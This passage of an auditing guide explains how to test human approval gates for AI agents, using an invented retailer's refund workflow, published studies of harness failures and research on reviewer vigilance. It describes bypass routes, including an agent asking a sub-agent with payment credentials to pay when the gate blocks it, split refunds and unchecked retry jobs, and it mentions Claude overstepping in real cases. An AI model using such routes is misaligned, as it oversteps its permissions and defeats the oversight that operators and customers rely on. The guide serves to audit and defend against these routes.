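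None of these studies examined a commercial agent deployment from the inside, and *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) states that its analysis does not yet fully cover systems with several agents. Google has applied STPA to large systems in daily use, though most were not agents. It reports that each analysis took weeks of engineering time, and that together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios before they caused any outages.

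The quality of an STPA depends heavily on the team's skill with the method. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) audited a government-funded STPA project against the industry standard SAE J3307. The team was talented and used the right vocabulary, but it had not addressed 57 of 70 items in the standard, although the standard came out only in March 2025. Thomas and Young attribute the result to a lack of training, planning and an experienced facilitator. Google likewise found that two days were not enough to teach people to draw useful control structures.

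Language models can suggest candidate failures, as they did for Carlucci and colleagues, but the quality varies. When Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse the tool's own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight of its governance rules, while a weaker pair recovered only three. A retailer's auditor can use the four categories as a set of questions with little effort. If the report describes the work as STPA, readers should be able to see who did it and what experience they had.

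### How companies build an approval gate

An auditor who knows how approval usually works can look for faults at each step. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a common design. The workflow pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the paused task. An approval application receives the token and shows the case to a reviewer. The application then returns the token with the reviewer's decision, and the workflow continues or fails.

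Before a person can review an action, something has to decide that the action needs review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a typical order: the software blocks forbidden actions, lets through those on an "allow" list, and sends the rest to a human. The auditor should read the allow list first, since nothing on it reaches a reviewer. AWS advises against relying on a language model to sort actions if the model reads untrusted content from the request, because a customer could write a message that makes a large refund look routine.

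Some systems use labels on the tools, such as "destructive" or "read-only", to decide which actions need a person's approval. Doshi and colleagues point out that these labels are optional in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. If a refund tool has no label, the auditor needs to find out whether the software asks a person or lets the refund through.

**Pausing.** The auditor checks that the refund really waits for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building agents, describes a "soft gate" at which the agent goes ahead and tells the user, who can then undo the action. The audit doesn't count this as an approval gate, though it may suit a draft email. In a true pause, as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes it, the software halts the run and saves its state. The auditor should find out where the software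 saves the waiting refund and which other programs can read it.

A request for human review must go to a reviewer, or to a backup when that reviewer is away. AWS recommends storing the full case, including the agent's reasoning and the data it used, before sending the notification. An auditor can then see what information the reviewer had available, even if the customer's record has since changed.

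**Waiting.** Every queue needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. AWS says the fallback should typically be to block the action, while the *Hitchhiker's Guide* also allows the agent to "proceed with safe default". A retailer keen to please customers might consider paying a refund the safe default. In one AWS product, badly written code for waiting stops the agent from answering health checks, and the session ends after 15 minutes. The auditor should ask what happens to a pending refund when its session ends this way.

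**Resuming.** Reviewers in the AWS design never handle the token themselves, because the approval application holds the credentials. Any other program with the token and those credentials could also approve a refund. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes software that controls what agents may execute. After a person approves an action, the software checks it again under the current rules before releasing it, which could catch a refund that another employee paid in the meantime. The auditor also checks whether the approval covers a specific amount and customer, and whether it could release a second payment. Live testing is needed to establish whether the system actually blocks refunds that lack approval.

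AWS lists what to record for each review: the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* calls for a record of every proposed action, whether the software allowed it, denied it or sent it to a person. The allowed actions are particularly useful to the auditor because they include any that should have had a gate but didn't.

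### Where control points go missing

**Standing permissions** can be narrower than "always allow refunds". AWS suggests tying each to a specific command or resource and making it easy to revoke. But the *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that developers might let the agent automatically take any type of action that users always approve. A reviewer who correctly approves 500 refunds in a row could then lose the chance to reject the next one. Carlucci and colleagues expect such exceptions to build up over months, each for a sensible reason, and propose tracking their number and age. The auditor can export every standing permission with its owner and date, then count the actions taken under each. Some tools also have a single setting that removes every gate, such as the most permissive of Claude Code's permission levels.

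**Retry jobs** resend operations that failed. They usually run on a timer, often with their own credential, and their developers may have assumed that everything in the "failed" list had already passed review. To test that assumption, the auditor finds every program that writes to the list and reads the job's code to see whether it checks for an approval.

**Bulk tools** let one command carry out many actions. Grouping related requests for approval, as the *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends, can spare reviewers some interruptions, but it also turns many decisions into one. Bulk actions may also bypass the $200 threshold. If a recall leads the agent to submit 600 refunds of $90, the retailer pays $54,000 without any single refund reaching the threshold. The auditor needs to know whether the threshold applies to each refund, each order, each customer or the whole file.

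**Sub-agents with their own credentials** can do things the main agent cannot. The invented retailer's fraud-checking agent can send payment instructions, although its job is only to give an opinion. If the gate blocks the main agent, it might ask the fraud checker to pay instead. To prevent this, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires the software to check permissions again at every hand-off and forbids agents from getting around a refusal by using another tool or agent. To see whether a deployment follows these rules, the auditor traces each sub-agent's credentials separately and checks whose authority it uses when it acts.

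**Hand-offs between organisations** are harder because no one company controls the whole route. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The company's controls reach less far in each successive case. Suppose an independent seller on the retailer's website uses an agent to approve returns. The retailer's agent receives "return approved" and pays the refund, though a person at the seller may or may not have checked the return. The retailer cannot install a gate in the seller's system, but it can treat the message as a request and put its own gate before the payment. The map should show where the retailer's control ends and what the retailer accepts from the other organisation without checking.

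**Late approval** is easy to miss because the approval screen looks normal. The agent might email the customer "your refund is on its way" before asking the reviewer to approve the refund. The reviewer can still stop the payment, but knows that doing so would break a promise to the customer. To catch this, the auditor compares the time of each approval request with the times of every message and transaction in the same case.

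### The finished map

In the invented case, the processor's list shows three credentials that can issue card refunds without anyone logging in. One belongs to the agent, one to the fraud-checking agent and one to a night-time retry job that is missing from the retailer's diagram.

An engineer wrote the job before the agent existed, to resend refunds when the connection to the processor dropped, and it has worked reliably for years. When the retailer added the approval screen, the new software began writing its own errors to the same "failed" list that the job reads. If the screen doesn't respond when the agent submits a large refund, the refund goes on that list, and at 3 a.m. the job sends it straight to the processor without approval. Nobody intended this bypass, and both programs work as their authors wanted.

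The retailer pays 2,150 large refunds each month. Of these, 2,000 pass the approval screen, and the other 150 (7%, or about five a night) reach the payment system through the retry job. The finished map looks like this.

| Route to the customer | What starts it | Point of no return | Person who can act in time | Large refunds a month | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card refund through the approval screen | The agent | 4 a.m. batch | Reviewer | 2,000 | Gate exists; test whether it binds |
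| Card refund through the retry job | A timer at 3 a.m. | 4 a.m. batch, an hour later | Nobody: no alert, and no staff on shift | 150 | Bypass route in use |
| Several smaller card refunds on one order | The agent | 4 a.m. batch | Nobody | None found | Bypass route open but unused |
| Card refund by the fraud-checking agent | A message from the main agent | 4 a.m. batch | Nobody | None found | Bypass route open but unused |
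| File of bulk refunds | A supervisor, using a list from the agent | 4 a.m. batch | Supervisor, once per file | None found | One decision can cover many refunds |
| Store credit | The agent | When the customer spends it | Nobody | None possible: the tool has a $50 cap | No gate needed while the cap holds |

The two unused bypass routes stay on the map because the agent could still use them. Removing the fraud checker's permission to pay would close one of them with almost no downside. Whether approval is the right control for the other routes is a separate judgement.

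The map shows that the claim "a person approves every refund above $200" is false. No sample from the approval screen would have revealed this, however large. The 150 refunds may all have been owed, so the map doesn't show that the retailer lost money.

The auditor can also use the processor's log to check the map. The auditor matches every payment to a route, adding up payments on the same order to catch split refunds. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a missing payment and an extra one could cancel out. If a payment fits no route, the map is incomplete, and the auditor has to trace that payment back to whatever sent it.

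## Testing whether a decision controls what happens

The map of control points shows where a person can approve or reject a refund, but not whether the decision changes what the payment system does. A reviewer might click "reject" and see the rejection in the log, while the payment system still sends the refund.

An ordinary programming mistake can leave a person's decision with no effect on what happens next. The software company Elastic offers a workflow tool with a ready-made approval step. According to Elastic's *waitForApproval* documentation, clicking "Decline" finishes the step successfully and does not stop the workflow, so the developer has to make the later steps check the answer. If the developer forgets, both buttons do the same thing.

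Looking at the screen won't reveal the mistake. HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme for information security, requires that people be able to intervene in actions started by an AI model. Its example test is to review the application and confirm that they can. An assessor might see a "Decline" button and pass the application. To test the third of the five claims, that the decision governs the action, someone has to click the button and the auditor has to check whether the money moved.

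### Two obligations

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, split this claim into two obligations that an auditor can test separately:

- **Refusal safety.** No action that the person denied takes effect after the decision. If the system carries out a denied action and later reverses it, that still counts as a failure.
- **Bounded authorization completeness.** Every action that the person approved is complete by a deadline, provided it is still possible and its conditions still hold.

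Let A be the actions the person approved in their latest decision, D the actions they denied, X the actions that take effect after the decision, and done(H) the actions completed by the deadline H. Then:

Refusal safety: X ∩ D = ∅ (nothing that took effect was denied)

Completeness: every eligible action in A is also in done(H)

Work still pending: P = A − done(H)

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer requests refunds of $300 for a coat and $250 for shoes, and the reviewer approves the coat and rejects the shoes. A then contains the coat and D contains the shoes. Refunding both items would break refusal safety, while refunding neither would break completeness.

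The word "eligible" matters because an agent is sometimes right not to act. If the price has changed since the approval, the agent may need to ask again. Deng and colleagues count this case as unfinished but distinguish it from cases where the agent dropped the work.

Meeting only one of these obligations shows little. The researchers scored two trivial programs on 100 cases. One did nothing, so it prevented all 100 denied actions but completed none of the approved ones. The other did everything, so it completed all 100 approved actions but also carried out all 100 denied ones.

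Completeness affects control as well as customer service. If approved refunds keep disappearing, staff will look for another way to pay them, and that way may have no approval gate.

### The paired test

The test for both obligations runs the same case twice and changes only the decision. For a refund, the auditor would:

1. Choose a realistic request and write down every change that each decision should cause.
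2. Run the request on the test copy as far as the approval screen, and save the state of every connected system.
3. Approve it, let the workflow finish, and list what changed.
4. Restore the saved state, reject the same request, and list what changed.

The approval run is a check that the test itself works. If no money moves after a rejection, the rejection may have blocked the payment, or the test copy may be unable to pay anyone. Deng and colleagues dropped two of 67 public workflows from their comparison because those workflows failed this check.

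The auditor must read the result from the business system, because a "success" message can leave out other changes that the action caused. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved change to an invoice that succeeds but also sets off a database trigger, a small program that runs whenever the table changes. The trigger creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's software, EffectMatch, compares all the lasting changes within a defined boundary with the approved ones before making them permanent. In tests on twelve business tasks with planted faults, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault and let the clean runs through.

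An auditor can make the same comparison by hand. For the retailer, the auditor would check the payment processor, store credit, stock records and outgoing email, as well as the order's status. Zhang and colleagues don't let the agent write the list of approved changes or report the outcome, because it would then be certifying its own work.

An auditor should also wait until every scheduled job on the map has run before recording a result. In the invented case, a refund rejected at 2 p.m. might end up on the "failed" list, and the retry job would send it at 3 a.m. An auditor who checked at 2:05 p.m. would miss this and record a pass.

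### What the study found at each layer

Deng and colleagues looked for failures in the model, which chooses the action; the harness, which pauses and resumes the run; and the workflow, which connects the decision to its effect.

Three models (GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) each handled 100 paired cases from a simulated online shop. They carried out no denied action and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In several of the other seven cases, the model asked again about something the person had already approved. In one, it confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order. In another, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which was arguably correct. In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, 68 (about 2%) were left unfinished.

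The harnesses did worse. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, though it ran none of the 672 rejected ones. It had saved the approval and the customer's data, but when the pause came where parallel branches met or where the workflow chose a branch, it lost the record that the approved step still had to run. After the researchers fixed that record-keeping, all 672 approved actions ran.

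Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost one of two approvals when both arrived in the same reply. The researchers tried this on three tasks with each model, and each time only one of the two approved cancellations went ahead. Both cancellations went ahead when the approvals arrived in separate replies.

A third framework, Agno, acted on approvals that no longer applied. In four cases, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up part of the reserve. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four cases with each model.

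At the workflow layer, the researchers replayed public workflows from n8n, a tool for linking applications. Of 59 that allowed a fair comparison, four acted despite a rejection. Three sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post without checking the decision. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". All four had passed a check that the workflow contained a gate.

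The models complied with every rejection in the paired test. The actions that went against a decision came from the surrounding software, and an audit of the model alone would have missed those actions.

These figures don't measure how often companies' deployments fail in general. Deng and colleagues constructed many of the cases to provoke failures. They also repeated them under different settings, so the CrewAI result comes from only 42 source tasks. They picked 100 of 5,606 public n8n workflows, looking for approval paths they could interpret. Companies' private workflows may be better or worse, and later versions of the frameworks may behave differently. But the study shows that widely available software can fail in each of these ways, so these failures are worth testing for.

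### Eight tests for an approval gate

The auditor can turn these findings into a list of tests for every route that has a gate. The examples use the invented refund case.

| Test | What the auditor does | What a failure looks like in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Rejects a $450 refund | A rejection, followed by a payment on the same order |
| Approve | Approves a $450 refund, then sends the approval again | An approval with no payment by the deadline, or with two |
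| Partial approval | Approves the coat and rejects the shoes | Payments for both, for neither, or for the shoes |
| Withdrawal | Approves a refund, then withdraws the approval before the 4 a.m. batch | A withdrawal, then a refund in that night's batch |
| Changed conditions | Approves a refund, then changes a fact that the approval relied on | A payment based on an approval older than the change, with no new check in between |
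| Timeout | Leaves a request unanswered, then approves it late | A payment with no decision, often exactly at the time limit, or a late approval that pays a closed request |
| Restart | Crashes the software while it waits, before it sends the payment and just after | Two payments with a restart between them, or an approval that leads to nothing |
| Emergency stop | Stops the system with refunds at every stage | New payment instructions after the stop, from any credential |

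The auditor should also try to approve a refund using an account that has no authority to do so. Elastic's tool can post approval links to Slack, where people can use them without signing in to the main application. Elastic warns against using these links for actions that are hard to reverse. If the retailer used them for refunds, the log might show that someone approved a payment but not whether that person was a reviewer.

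**Withdrawal.** *HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes separating the approval of an action from sending it. Majid has not yet built or measured this design. An approval creates a right to send one exact action at most once. Immediately before sending, the software checks that the approval still holds, then uses up the right. If the approval is withdrawn before then, the action is not sent.

The retailer can still stop a refund after the system sends it, because its processor accepts cancellations until 4 a.m. The auditor therefore withdraws one approval before the system sends the refund and another afterwards. The second withdrawal should trigger a cancellation.

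The person's message may also fail to reach the software that holds the approval. In Deng and colleagues' tests of Agno, a message withdrew one transfer and approved another, but the software made the withdrawn transfer before processing the message. In the logs, the conversation contains a withdrawal while the approval is still open.

**Changed conditions.** *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer's agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when given, but it doesn't cover the revised claim.

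The proposed software records the facts behind each approval and cancels the permission to pay if one of them changes. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it identified all 15 approvals that later became invalid. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and started a recovery for the other. The comparison system was designed never to recheck an approval, so the replay provides little evidence of how the software compares with a good rival. Two of the paper's authors have links to a vendor.

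For the refund, the auditor could approve $450 and then record that the customer kept half the goods. In a second run, the auditor should change something irrelevant, such as the customer's phone number. If that also cancels the approval, reviewers will have to approve the same refund requests repeatedly and may stop reading them.

**Timeout.** Products handle an unanswered request very differently, so the auditor can't assume that silence means no:

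- In Elastic's tool the step fails after 24 hours by default.
- In n8n, a developer can set a limit on the wait. When it runs out, the workflow resumes automatically, according to n8n's *Wait*. Unless a later step checks for a decision, the refund could go out.
- Temporal's *Approval Pattern*, a guide for another workflow tool, says that a timeout typically leads to rejection or to a more senior person.
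- IBM's *Suspend and resume workflow runs* describes a workflow that stays suspended. If an answer arrives late, the system refuses it and marks the run as failed.

The auditor can shorten the time limit on the test copy to avoid waiting a day, then check the live setting separately. In the full payment log, a cluster of refunds issued exactly 24 hours after they were requested would suggest that the timer is triggering the approvals.

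**Restart.** The hardest crash to test is one that happens after the system sends a refund but before it receives a reply. The software's own records then can't show whether the customer has the money. Sending the refund again might pay the customer twice, and marking it as failed might leave a false record. Majid's rule is to record the outcome as unknown, hold any related work, and check the refund's status in the target system. A restart must never let the software send again using a permission it has already used.

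Even a perfect rule of this kind controls only the instructions the retailer sends. A fault at the processor could still turn one instruction into two payments, which is another reason to check the result there.

To test the emergency stop, the auditor prepares refunds at several stages: waiting for a reviewer, approved but not sent, sent but not yet in the batch, and on the retry list. Someone who would be on duty in a real emergency then uses the stop. The auditor measures how long that person takes to find it and how long payment instructions continue after they use it.

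The auditor counts the status of refunds already in progress as unknown until the processor confirms each one. At the hypothetical retailer, switching off the agent would leave the 3 a.m. retry job running, so the test would fail overnight. The auditor should also restart the system and check that it doesn't process the backlog without the approvals still needed.

### Tracing a failure through the logs

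When a test fails, the retailer needs to know what to repair. Deng and colleagues compare four records in order: the person's decision, the action the model requested, the instruction the software sent, and the effect in the business system. The first record that doesn't match the one before it shows where to look for the fault.

If a refund was approved but the model never requested it, the model may have misread the case or lost track of the remaining work. If the model requested the refund but the software sent nothing, or sent an outdated version, the fault is probably in the harness. If a refund went out after a rejection, some later step probably failed to apply the decision. One case can contain several faults, so the auditor repeats the test after each repair.

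The researchers' automated version of this method correctly labelled 120 planted faults and 20 clean cases. Since they planted the faults to fit the categories, this mainly shows that the rules are consistent.

The method depends on an identifier that links all four records. The identifier also lets the auditor search the whole audit period for the same patterns. Without it, the auditor has to match refunds by amount and time, which becomes unreliable when many customers buy the same coat.

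### How many clean tests are enough

If a gate fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. The auditor wants enough tests for that chance to be no more than 5% if the true failure rate is as high as p. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−p)

For p = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean tests to support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. For p = 1%, it gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 clean tests to support a rate below 1%. The confidence level means that a gate failing at least 5% of the time would pass all 59 tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the gate's failure rate is below 5%.

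*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for the same problem. If a certain complication has not occurred in n operations, its highest plausible risk is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without the complication can rule out a risk much above 5%, but not one of 2%.

The hypothetical retailer sends 2,000 large refunds a month through its approval screen. A 5% failure rate would affect 100 of them, and a 1% rate would affect 20. So 59 tests without a failure might satisfy an auditor if a failure only delays a refund, but they are weak evidence if a failure pays out a refund that a reviewer refused.

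Government auditors use similar numbers. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the guide for auditing US federal agencies, sets samples of 45 items for 90% confidence and 58 for 95% (very slightly below 95%, to be exact) when the tolerable failure rate is 5% and the sample contains no failures. To allow one failure at 90% confidence, an auditor must start with 78 items.

The auditor has to choose the sample size before testing begins. An auditor who finds a failure among 45 items can't add 33 more and apply the rule for 78, because that would give a bad control a second chance to pass. The manual also counts an item as a failure if the auditor has no satisfactory way to test it. If the log for a sampled refund is missing and nothing else can show what happened, the auditor has to count that refund as a failure and can't replace it with another.

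The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the real cases. Approving the same $450 refund 59 times tests that refund thoroughly but provides very little evidence about orders with three items and a discount code.

### When one test per route is enough

Repeating a test adds little when ordinary code makes the decision by a fixed rule. If the payment system refuses every refund above $200 without a recorded approval, it will give the same answer to the same input tomorrow. Financial auditors have long relied on this consistency. The *Journal of Accountancy*, explaining a US auditing standard, noted that it may let auditors test less when a computer does the processing.

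The PCAOB standard goes further by letting auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that the control hasn't changed and if the company's controls over program changes and access still work. They must test it again after a time that depends on the circumstances. According to the standard, such a control may depend on tables and settings outside its own code. At the retailer, for example, someone could raise the threshold from $200 to $2,000 in a settings table without touching the program that checks it.

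One test per route means one test for each kind of input that the rule treats differently. The auditor would try refunds of $199, $200 and $201, a refund in another currency, and a request with the decision left blank. Varying the inputs matters more than repeating the same test. In the ADK failure, the framework lost an approval every time two arrived in a combined reply. One test with a combined reply would have found the fault, which a thousand tests with separate replies would have missed.

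Auditors need to repeat a test when a model chooses what happens. Deng and colleagues ran 20 selected tasks five times each with GPT-6.1-Sol. It completed 96 of the 100 approvals, and the four failures were in three tasks that it completed on other attempts. An auditor who ran each task once could easily have seen no failures. Tests of crashes and simultaneous requests also need repeating, because their results can depend on timing even when no model is involved.

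The same gate can need both approaches. Suppose fixed code at the invented retailer blocks every rejected refund, but the agent has to send each approved refund itself. The auditor could test the block with a few varied rejections. To support a failure rate below 1% for approvals, the auditor would need 299 runs on varied orders in which the agent sent every approved refund correctly. If fixed code also sent the approved refunds, the agent could no longer fail to send one, and the auditor could replace most of those 299 runs with one test for each kind of refund.

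## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong proposals

Even if an approval gate enforces every decision, a wrong refund is still paid when a reviewer approves it. The fourth of the five claims is that reviewers can catch errors, and do. Their ability to catch errors depends largely on their working conditions, but finding out whether they actually do requires counting the errors they stop and the errors they miss.

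### What a reviewer needs

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, publishes a toolkit for organisations that use AI in decisions about people. The toolkit's *Human review* page asks organisations to give reviewers training, suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload, enough time, and enough independence to challenge a decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that a reviewer shouldn't gain from approving, and that output targets shouldn't discourage careful reading. These requirements can be grouped into five conditions, and the auditor can collect evidence on each.

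| Condition | Evidence to collect | Warning sign in the invented refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Past cases exactly as they appeared on the reviewer's screen | The screen shows the agent's summary but not the order record |
| Time | Staff rotas, case volumes, logged time per decision | The rota has too few hours to read every case |
| Competence | Training records, qualifications, answers to old cases with known outcomes | Training covered the software but not the returns policy |
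| Authority to refuse | Written procedures, and a list of refusals that managers reversed | Supervisors regularly reverse rejections for valued customers |
| No penalty for refusing | Targets, bonuses, appraisals, and the steps a rejection takes | Approving takes one click, while rejecting takes a written explanation |

A training record shows only that someone attended. To test competence, the auditor can give each reviewer a few old cases with known answers, away from the queue and with no time limit. A reviewer who gets these wrong probably lacks knowledge or information. If a reviewer gets them right but misses similar cases in the live queue, the cause is more likely to be time, pressure or attention, and more training won't help much.

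Penalties for refusing seldom appear in a written policy. The auditor can look for them by rejecting a test refund and timing every step, including any form to fill in and any call from a supervisor. The auditor can also find out what happened to the reviewer who refused most often last year.

### What review times can show

The invented retailer schedules 20 hours of review time a month for the 2,000 large refunds that pass through its approval screen, which is 36 seconds per refund. The auditor asks several experienced reviewers to read a sample of order records at a normal pace and finds that each record takes 90 seconds.

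Reading all 2,000 records would take 50 hours. In 20 hours the team can read at most 800, so reviewers must decide at least 1,200 refunds a month without reading the whole record. The auditor can work this out from the rota before observing any reviews. The shortage of review time can also grow without anyone deciding to cut review. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* gives the example of an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week after it adopts AI, while the review team stays the same size.

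In the best-known use of timing data, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal documents, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and former Cigna doctors said they signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the checks happened after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care.

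Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that doctors weren't reading the files one by one. It doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong, because a simple rule can be right without a doctor's help. Cigna's reply is mostly about whether these claims needed a close reading and what harm could follow. An insurer could reasonably argue that the claims didn't need one, but it would then be hard to describe the process as individual review by a doctor.

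Long review times are much weaker evidence than short ones. A log may record four minutes for a refund because the reviewer read everything or because they stepped away. Averages can also mislead, since an average of 30 seconds might mean that every review took about that long or that three-second clicks were mixed with a few long investigations. The auditor should therefore look at the full spread of times and at what the reviewer opened. If the order history sits behind a link that reviewers clicked in 10% of cases, they decided the other 90% without it.

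*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that reviewers' attention may be fading if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, if harder cases take no longer than easy ones, or if reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These are suggested signs based on earlier research, and reviewers may also get faster with practice. The auditor can use them to decide which weeks and cases to examine first.

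### Why approval rates prove little

Companies often offer the approval rate as evidence because their software already records it. Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of correct proposals that reviewers reject by mistake. Then:

approval rate = 1 − e·c − (1 − e)·f

Suppose reviewers at the invented retailer approve 99% of the agent's 2,000 proposed refunds and never reject a correct one. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, the reviewers stop all 20 bad refunds. If 10% are wrong, they stop 20 and approve the other 180. The approval rate is 99% in both cases, and it would also be 99% if reviewers rejected 1% of proposals at random.

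The same doubt applies to figures from Anthropic's Claude Code, which can ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. It also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and took the contrast as a sign that many people approve permission requests by reflex.

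That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe, so a careful user would approve most of them too. People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, such as preferring a different design.

An approval rate also leaves out actions that people have stopped reviewing. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Those users may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer single steps but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting may work well for a programmer who is watching the screen, but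 it would do little to stop a refund that goes out at 4 a.m. when nobody is watching.

Override rates, which measure how often reviewers go against the agent, have the same weakness when taken alone, but they are useful for comparing reviewers. If the software assigns refunds to reviewers at random, and over several hundred cases one reviewer rejects 6% while another rejects 0.2%, the two are not applying the same standard. The rates don't show which reviewer is right, so the auditor has to decide some of their cases again. The ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it, which helps the auditor judge whether reviewers read the cases. A reviewer who gives specific reasons probably did, while one who pastes "policy" into every entry may not have.

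### How people supervise agents in practice

There is little direct research on people supervising AI agents at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers put a lot of effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan before the agent started. They rarely watched it work, and most of their checking came afterwards, when they relied on four shortcuts:

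- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about, where they couldn't judge its work.

One developer reviewed every line of a feature, decided "they looked legit", and shipped it in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Several checked production code closely but let the agent run freely on prototypes.

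Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. The study can't show how common each shortcut is, but it gives an auditor specific things to look for. For example, a refund reviewer who reads the agent's summary instead of the order record is using the first shortcut. The auditor can test for this with a case where the summary doesn't match the record.

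People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an answer they saw before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. An auditor can turn this idea into a test by giving two similar groups of reviewers the same old cases, including some the agent got wrong, and showing the agent's recommendations to only one group. If that group misses more of the errors, the recommendations are making reviewers worse at catching them.

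The paper goes further, arguing that supervising an automated system weakens the skills that supervision needs. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine handles, the less practice its operators get for stepping in. The usual objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. The paper's answer is that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act partway through a long task. Nobody has yet followed the reviewers of AI agents for long enough to settle this. An auditor can check for a loss of skill at one company by comparing reviewers' results on a set of old cases this year with last year's.

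The largest direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check called auto mode blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

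Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and the fastest clickers may also be the ones who reach 50 requests. The figures don't predict how a refund team would do, because reviewing is that team's main job, not an interruption. But the test was large and measured whether people stop a wrong action, which a 97% approval rate can't show.

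The retailer could replace its reviewers with an automated check of this kind, which might be safer for some actions. But Anthropic found that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and it didn't recommend the check as a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. The retailer would also have to stop saying that a person approves every refund above $200.

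### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers may miss a larger share of an agent's wrong proposals as the agent improves and makes fewer of them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search for target objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper lists later studies that found the same effect with baggage images, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

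Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at their normal work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary caseload of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study.

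People may miss very rare targets even more often. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So reviewers who are good at spotting a common error, such as a wrong amount, may still miss an unusual fraud.

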